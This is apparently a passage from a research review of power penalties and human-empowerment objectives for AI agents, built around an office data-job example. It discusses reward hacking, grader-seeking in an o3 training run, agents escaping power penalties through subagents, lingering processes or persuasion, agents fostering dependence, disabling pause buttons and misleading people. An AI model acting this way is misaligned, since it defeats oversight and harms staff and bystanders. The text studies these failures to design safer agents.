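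Larger language models may understand the reward process much better. One of Turner's arguments in 2022 was that a network wouldn't know about reward early in training, when its goals were forming. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he withdraws this argument for language models, which have already read about reward when reinforcement learning starts. He now thinks models are more likely to pursue reward directly than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't make them do so spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge Claude toward modifying its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

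Turner distinguishes this kind of tampering from finding unintended solutions, which frontier models do often. For example, a model might write the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. For a power penalty, unintended solutions are the greater concern. An agent that scores well by leaving a second agent in charge has found an unintended solution, and it doesn't need to tamper with the score or value it for its own sake.

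A July 2026 test suggests that training can make models more responsive to what they believe a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, that preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote in the style its grader preferred, the researchers could attribute the difference to beliefs about the grader.

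They applied this test to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to follow the grader generally grew over the run, while its preference for other authorities changed less and stayed near zero. In a test of whether the model would break a promise to finish a task, the late-stage model's honesty also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. This doesn't refute Turner, since the researchers count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks the grader's approval only as a means to something else. But a model that adapts to its beliefs about grading might also adapt to the details of a power measure. If it understood that the measure covered only its own abilities, it could work out how to build a subagent that random exploration would never find.

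A simpler version requires no such understanding. Software agents start scripts and background processes as part of ordinary work, and an agent may happen to leave one running that keeps control of a job. If the process adds nothing to what the agent itself can do, the penalty stays low and training can reinforce the habit. There seems to be no published test of whether this happens in practice.

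### Influence through people

Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could persuade a person to do what it wants done instead of building something to do it. If that person then acts independently, they are in much the same position as Armstrong's subagent. The agent has changed what will happen without becoming more able to pursue the auxiliary goals.

General measures do detect other influence through people, as long as the model of the world includes how those people respond. Suppose an agent has an even chance of changing the nightly report by itself and, if that fails, can ask staff to change it. If staff would agree 20% of the time, the agent's chance of success is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.60. If it has earned a reputation for good advice and staff would agree 90% of the time, the chance is 0.95. AUP would include this gain of 0.35 in its penalty. But if the model contains only files and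 accounts, the chance is 0.50 in both cases, so the agent's reputation has no effect on the penalty.

Dependence works similarly. Option C has a high penalty in the examples because the attainable utilities assume that staff will ask before every change. If staff ignored the rule, it would give the agent no power, and if they followed an unwritten habit, the agent might have power that didn't appear in its files. The same technical access can therefore give the agent very different amounts of influence.

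POWER measures an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Stavrianos (2021), in a project that Turner supervised, points out that a member of a team can achieve almost anything if the others carry out every request, and very little if they sabotage the work. The single-agent definition of POWER does not account for this difference. Stavrianos's multi-agent version calculates each agent's power given the strategies the others follow. To use it in an office, designers would have to know how staff behave, but an agent that persuades people changes how they behave.

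Persuasion is probably the hardest case. Suppose the agent convinces a manager that it is dangerous to let staff edit the data job. If the manager then approves whatever the agent suggests, the agent's attainable utility rises and AUP can count the gain. But the manager might lock the job permanently and never consult the agent again. If the locked job runs faster, the agent gets a higher task reward. Staff would have lost control of the job, but the agent might be no more able to pursue any auxiliary goal than before. A penalty on any change in attainable utility would apply only if the lock also made the agent less able to pursue those goals.

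Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment also misses this kind of indirect influence, and they note that more options don't always mean more capability. In a salary negotiation, one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. Likewise, an agent may gain more from one manager's trust than from access to a dozen unimportant accounts.

Designers might try to close the gap by penalizing an auxiliary goal's attainability no matter who brings it about. A commenter on Armstrong's post considered a change of this kind, which would remove the no-op from the comparison. The commenter objected that the agent would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at the goal, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. In the data job, such a penalty could discourage the guide in Option D because it teaches staff to change the job themselves, which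 is why the company wants it.

### How this differs from a gap in a list

A general measure catches many sources of power that a list misses, such as an unlisted password or a repair that only the agent understands, as long as it uses varied goals and good estimates. It still misses power that the agent has transferred to something else, or has restricted only in the ways the measure checks.

Subagents are harder to exploit than a missing list entry, because Armstrong's agent has to give up control and program the subagent carefully, while an agent facing a list only has to pick a different resource. Influence through people is a more ordinary problem, because it requires no clever construction and an agent that answers questions all day has many chances to gain it.

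Lists don't solve this problem either. *SysAdmin* detected power-seeking every time its prompts explicitly told models to seek power. But it places the models in a Linux system, and none of its five headings is about influence over people. The other failures that stood out in its tests were exploiting badly specified tasks and resisting changes to goals.

A list could still cover some of the gaps in a general measure. A server can log when an agent starts a process that outlives the task, creates an account for another agent or delegates permissions. Designers could attach a fixed penalty to each of these actions and use AUP for the rest. The list would be incomplete and would penalize some legitimate automation, but an agent that moved power into a second agent would find it harder to avoid both penalties. Persuasion leaves no comparable event to log. For example, advice to check every change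 with the agent may be sensible in one company but start to make another dependent on the agent.

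## Measuring the power of people instead of the agent's

If a manager locks the data job on the agent's advice, staff lose control of it but the agent may gain nothing, so a measure of the agent's power can miss the loss. Designers could instead measure what staff can do and reward the agent for keeping or raising it. That measure would detect the loss whether control passed to the agent, a second agent or a cautious manager.

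Suppose staff sometimes want to change the nightly report. They succeed 30% of the time while the job is broken, 70% after the plain repair in Option A, and 90% with the guide from Option D. In Option C, the agent makes every change it approves without error but turns down half the requests, so staff succeed 50% of the time. In Option E, a second agent does the same. This table adds staff's chance of success to the task reward:

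| Option | Task reward | Staff's chance of success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A: repairs and stops | 1 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| B: keeps a credential | 1 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| C: staff must ask the agent | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| D: writes a guide for staff | 1.2 | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| E: staff must ask a second agent | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The agent picks D. Option E, which had the highest total under AUP, now scores no higher than C. The exact weight on staff's chance matters much less than λ did when the AUP penalty covered any change. The agent picks D at any weight above 0.75, and no weight is high enough to make it leave the job broken, because the repair itself helps staff.

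Option B shows the disadvantage. Keeping an administrator credential does not reduce staff's power until the agent uses it, so B scores the same as A.

### Counting other agents' future reward

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, trained agents on their own reward plus a share of what others could expect to earn later. When the agent finishes its work in state s′, its reward for the last step is

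α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ P(V)V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, each V is a value function that somebody else might have, and P(V) is its probability. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ are the weights given to the agent's own reward and to other people's rewards. V can belong to someone whose abilities differ from the agent's, such as an employee without administrator access.

The researchers tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. In one experiment, both worked at the same time, the second followed fixed rules, and the first received a share of the second's reward at every step. With α₁ = 1, the results were:

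| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent lost 1 point by returning the key and the second gained 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the second agent's reward was enough to make the first return it. Even a small weight can therefore prevent large harms when the agent loses little by avoiding them. But a large weight on one person's reward can hurt someone else. In another example, a neighbor got very upset when anyone walked through her garden. With a weight of 10 on her reward, the agent gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

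The researchers also proposed a variant that discourages leaving others worse off than at the start but gives no credit for improvements. It would fail on the data job because staff's chance of success starts at 0.30 and every repair raises it. Each repair therefore gets the same credit of 0.30, and the agent picks C or E for the higher task reward. Rewarding an agent for preserving people's abilities thus requires a good baseline, as AUP does.

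What people receive can also differ from what they are able to do. If designers assume that staff care only about how fast the report arrives, Option C counts as the best outcome for staff, and the agent gets more reward for it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain a realistic set of value functions, and note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

### Limiting the power one agent has over another

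*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) measures power as the ability to harm. Li and Dennis wanted to stop one AI agent's failure from ruining the result for its whole team. They define agent j's power over agent i as the amount by which j could lower i's expected reward by taking the worst possible action for a single step. Each agent trains on its task reward minus λ times the power its teammates have over it.

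They tested this in a cooking game with two agents. Each agent has a private pot, and both can reach a shared pot that is closer. The team makes nine soups if one agent uses the shared pot and eight if both use their private pots. But either agent can ruin a soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient. With λ = 0.25, the penalty reduced the task reward from 104.9 to 94.4 and each agent's power over the other by about 60%.

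In a second version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion that subtracted 100,000 points, and λ was 0.0001. Computing the penalty at every step reduced each agent's power over the other from more than 100,000 to less than 140, and again lowered the task reward by about a tenth. A simpler method, which replaced a teammate's action with a hostile one at probability λ, left average power very high, probably because training included too few explosions for the agents to learn from.

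Designers would protect people by penalizing an AI agent for the power it has over staff. This could catch Option C, because that option would let the agent refuse an urgent change. But the data-job agent has administrator access whichever repair it chooses. If its most harmful single action is always to delete the customer table, the penalty will be nearly the same for every repair. The better of the two methods also needs a simulator that can go back and try a different action, and no such simulator exists for an office.

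### Training a language model to leave decisions to people

Both studies used small games. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a person types. They wanted an assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops when the programmer has a decision to make.

Their method, called Empower, needs only existing text. The researchers cut a finished program at a random point, give the assistant the first part, and train it to write what came next. They choose the length of this continuation with a second language model, π̂, which estimates how likely the text is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation for which

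−log₂ π̂(continuation | text so far) < η

With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80. Suppose π̂ gives the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. The first three together have a probability of 0.92, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.55, so the training example ends after three tokens.

The unpredictability of a person's next token limits how much information it can carry about the future, so writing predictable text gives a programmer little effective empowerment. An assistant that writes this text brings the programmer to the next real choice sooner. But a token can be unpredictable and still carry little information about the future. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program.

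Ellis and colleagues trained three small models on solutions to 4,138 programming-contest questions. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote these solutions and also played the programmer in a test on 554 new problems. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with an assistant fine-tuned in a more ordinary way.

The researchers then asked 18 people to work on a programming problem with two assistants in random order. One was a model trained with Empower using a looser threshold, η = 4, and the other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

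| Result | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would enjoy using Empower more, and 61% found its suggestions more relevant, but the difference in relevance was not statistically significant.

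This is the only method here that researchers have tried with language models and real users, and it needs neither a simulator nor human ratings. The user study can't separate the effect of the empowerment objective from the effect of making fewer and shorter suggestions, though the simulated test included assistants trained on short continuations. Ellis and colleagues also did not test whether programmers could do more on their own afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, warns that training for short-term user satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment, so users' preference for an assistant is weak evidence that it empowers them.

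Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could carry out actions that a person would predictably take. This could be risky when the action is an approval. If a manager approves 99% of requests, her approval is predictable enough to pass the threshold, so an agent trained this way might approve requests for her. But her control over the job depends on being able to refuse the other 1%.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

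Heitzig and Potham define a person's power by the goals that person could attain. They set out the approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The power of person h in state s, in bits, is

I_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)²

The sum covers every goal g the person might have, where a goal is a set of states to reach. C(s, g) is the chance that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay. It depends on how the person would act if they had that goal and how everyone else, including the AI agent, behaves.

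A person who can attain either of two goals for certain has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. A person with a 50% chance of attaining each of four goals has 0 bits, because the squared probabilities sum to 4 × 0.25 = 1 and log₂(1) = 0. Without the squaring, both people would have 1 bit. Squaring gives reliable options more weight, so the agent has a reason to reduce uncertainty.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from requirements. For example, adding a goal that the person can't attain must not change the result. Power over two unrelated matters must also add up, and this requirement leads to the logarithm. They choose an exponent of 2 partly for symmetry. With that exponent, a person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits of power, and a person has −log₂ k bits if chance alone picks the outcome.

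Suppose staff in the data job have two possible goals, one for each report format. Their power is then −0.03 bits after Option A, −1 bit after Option C and 0.70 bits after Option D, so the metric favors Option D, the guide.

As with empowerment, however, many trivial options can outweigh an important one. The metric counts every goal equally, so the result depends on how finely designers divide the goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this choice can distort the metric.

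To combine the power of several people, they use

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξI_h(s))

A higher ξ gives more protection to people with little power. If ξ = 1 and two employees have 1 bit each, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so P is 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so P is below 0 however much power the other gains. But the protection weakens in a larger group. With three employees at 1 bit each, the agent could take one person's last bit and still raise P by raising each of the other two above 2 bits. Protecting one person's last bit against gains by up to 1,023 others requires ξ = 10.

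The agent then aims for a high P over time, with extra weight on periods when people have little power. It chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one, because the metric may miss some aspects of power and an agent that fully maximized it could exploit those omissions.

In the 2025 experiment, a locked door separated a simulated person from most of a small gridworld. The agent didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without a task reward, but the experiment tested it with only one person, in a world small enough to store a value for every state.

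Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating the metric at larger scale and testing it. A search in early December 2026 did not find that paper. The newest follow-up, by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, is about the mathematical relationship between this kind of power and empowerment.

### The model of human behavior

The agent doesn't need to know what anyone currently wants, but it needs a model of how each person would act for each goal they might have. The model can include mistakes, habits, social norms and people's beliefs about one another.

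People's mistakes alone change the agent's behavior considerably. Suppose a person chooses among k options, each leading to a different goal, and picks the intended one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 2, a menu of 6 options gives the person about 1.09 bits of power and a menu of 20 gives 0.65, because the person would pick the intended option from the longer menu only 28% of the time. By contrast, an agent that maximized the person's empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Mistakes also affect how the agent handles commands. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the agent asks for confirmation once before acting.

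The 2025 version includes some deliberately unrealistic assumptions, such as that people expect the worst action the agent has not ruled out. This gives the agent a reason to make binding promises, such as labeling its buttons, because people can then plan around what it will do. The model of people is thus meant both to predict behavior and to create good incentives, and an assumption that helps with one may hurt the other.

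### Help that makes people dependent

The score of −1 bit for Option C depended on the agent refusing half of the requests. If the agent approved them all and still made no errors, staff could get either format for certain and would have 1 bit, more than the 0.70 they have with the guide. Making staff depend on the agent would then score higher, because the metric does not account for the chance that the agent stops helping.

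In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the agent plan as if it might break down or turn against people at some point. If staff expected to lose its help 20% of the time, C would give them 0.36 bits and D would win again. In this example, D wins whenever the assumed chance of failure is above 10%. The designers have to choose that chance, and Heitzig and Potham have not tested this approach.

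Dependence also affects whether people can pause the agent. A pause button gives people an extra option, but pausing takes away the agent's help. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the agent leaves the button working roughly as long as the chance of a pause at each step, times the bits of power the person would lose, is below 1. In a numerical example where help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, the agent disables the button if it expects to be paused more than about once every eleven steps. It also usually disables a button that would destroy it. The more people depend on the agent, the stronger its reason to resist being paused, so Option C could make a later correction harder.

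Heitzig and Potham list two further incentives that may be undesirable. An agent might mislead people about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would lead them to cooperate less and attain fewer goals. For example, it might tell each of two departments that the other has already agreed to share a server. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the difference between what people believe about one another and what the agent's model predicts.

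The agent might also gain more power than the people it helps. For example, it could share all of its research findings, some of which only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's own power keeps growing. It seems to be a problem if the agent's goals are unreliable, because the metric counts the agent's spare power as harmless only as long as the model predicts that the agent will use it well. Adding an AUP penalty on gains would at least separate Option B from Option A.

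### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that increases one person's power may reduce someone else's. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) raised this problem for caregiving, where an assistant works among relatives and other caregivers as well as the person it serves. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) later reported a larger study.

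The researchers generated 400 five-by-five gridworlds, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. They trained assistants either to increase the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. An assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander has less effective empowerment over an episode than with an assistant that acts at random. This table gives the share of worlds where that happened, with 100 worlds in each row:

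| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some worlds, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In others, it repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander moved near the user. The paper suggests that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowering assistant had less reason to freeze anyone, because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If so, a small assumption about other people's behavior explains much of the difference between 27% and 96%.

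The percentages also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one world, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so an assistant that leaves it alone counts as disempowering the bystander. The same assistant would count as causing no loss if it were compared with one that does nothing. The percentages therefore don't measure how often an assistant actively harms someone.

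As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 worlds where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The researchers note that it is not obvious how much weight to give each person, and that the method requires knowing what actions every bystander can take.

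The data job has bystanders too. The guide in Option D helps the staff who run the job, but it may let them change a report format that the finance department relies on. Whether D counts as raising human power overall depends on whether the designers remembered to include the finance department in the measure.

### Does this catch influence through people?

A measure of people's power falls when a subagent blocks staff, even if the agent doesn't control the subagent. Persuasion is still hard to detect, because such a measure depends on what people would do if they had a given goal. A manager who has locked the job on the agent's advice could unlock it if she wanted to, so her power has not changed. Her staff have less power, but Heitzig and Potham's metric averages over all the goals she might have, including those that would lead her to unlock the job. The metric shows the staff's loss only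 if the state includes what she now believes and the model predicts that this belief will make her refuse to unlock it.

Habits lead to the same problem. Suppose staff have the guide and would succeed 90% of the time if they changed the report themselves, but the agent has encouraged them to ask it instead and turns down half the requests. Their chance of success is 0.90 in a model where they always choose the best route, but 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 in one where they ask the agent 80% of the time out of habit.

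An agent rewarded for people's predicted power also benefits when the model making the predictions is too optimistic. For example, it could earn credit for a guide that the model predicts staff will read, even if nobody opens it. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and ask for independent attempts to break the approach.

Measuring people's power therefore moves much of the difficulty into the model of people, but people's power can be tested with the agent switched off. A company can switch it off for a day and ask staff to change the report, whereas designers may have to let a powerful agent practice using its power to find out what it could do. The staff test is too slow to supply a reward for every action, and a single day would not show staff losing skills over months. *Who's in Charge?* recommends analyzing many sessions with the same user, interviewing users and running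 randomized trials, which could show such losses. Regular tests of this kind could at least correct the model's predictions before the agent trains on them again.
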